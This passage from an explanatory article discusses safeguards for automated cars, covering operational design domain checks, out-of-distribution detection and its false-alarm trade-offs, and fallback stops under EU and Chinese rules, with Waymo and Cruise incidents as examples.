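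The cars may stay on the road for weeks while engineers do this work. As a safeguard, each car can check whether it is still within its ODD. The European Commission requires cars to recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, road markings and type of road, and to anticipate leaving the ODD. When a car reaches the boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in a condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

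This check won't catch an unlisted scenario such as the child turning back on a dry afternoon, because the rain, light and road type are all within their limits. It becomes useful once the maker knows about the problem and can narrow the ODD until the repair is ready, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into floodwater. Narrowing the ODD is harder in the child's case, since a car can't avoid every street where a child might change direction.

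A second safeguard is to detect inputs that differ from what the model learned. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain why an ODD check can't replace it. They use a traffic-sign detector built for Europe as an example:

| Sign | Inside the ODD? | Why the detector may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign | No | The developers did not build it for such signs |
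| A rare European sign | Yes | The training data contained too few examples |
| A European sign that training failed to teach the model | Yes | The developers chose settings that gave the best overall score |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs might catch the second sign because few training images resemble it. The third is harder to catch because the training images may have contained many similar signs, even though the model never learned to handle it.

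An unlisted scenario can also look familiar because only the order of events is unusual. Each camera frame of the child shows an ordinary child on an ordinary street, so a detector that examines one frame at a time has nothing unusual to detect. Koopman similarly observes that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. Hodge and colleagues therefore want detection to cover interactions between road users and the wider context, as well as the data themselves. Detectors that rely on the model's internal features may also miss differences that the model learned to ignore.

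A single miss rate for these detectors is difficult to give, because testers have to choose a set of unfamiliar inputs to measure it, and the result applies only to inputs like those. For example, a detector that catches 99% of pictures of zebras and aircraft may catch a much smaller share of children who turn back.

Even a good detector has to trade missed encounters against false alarms. Suppose 0.4% of encounters are of a new kind, and the detector catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. In 10,000 encounters, it would catch 36 of the 40 new ones and raise about 100 false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be unnecessary, and if the car stopped for each one, it could cause crashes behind it. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would then miss more than four of the new encounters. The missed encounters also tend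 to look the most familiar, so they may be the ones where the car's confidence is highest.

The last safeguard is the fallback manoeuvre. Under the EU rules, the car should normally aim to slow by no more than 4 m/s², so it needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Suppose it receives a warning about something unfamiliar 15 metres ahead but doesn't recognise it as a person. If it begins a normal fallback stop at once, it will still be travelling at about 31 km/h when it reaches them. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 12 metres, but only if the car recognises the risk of a collision. A fallback therefore works better for gradual problems, such as thickening fog, than for someone who suddenly steps out.

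The rules also cover where a car stops and when it may drive again. Under China's standard, if a fallback driver fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, the car should at least stop in its own lane. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the system can be reactivated only after someone restarts the powertrain. The EU allows a fully automated car to move again once its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

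That confirmation can be wrong, as when a remote worker gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about the school bus. After a collision, the EU rules require the car to aim to stop and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the car has already stopped with a person underneath it, moving to a better position could be the most dangerous thing it does, as the Cruise crash showed. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the two safety standards used to demonstrate compliance cover driving only until the vehicle stops. Makers therefore need to include scenarios that begin after the car has stopped, with people around it and the decision whether to move still to be made.
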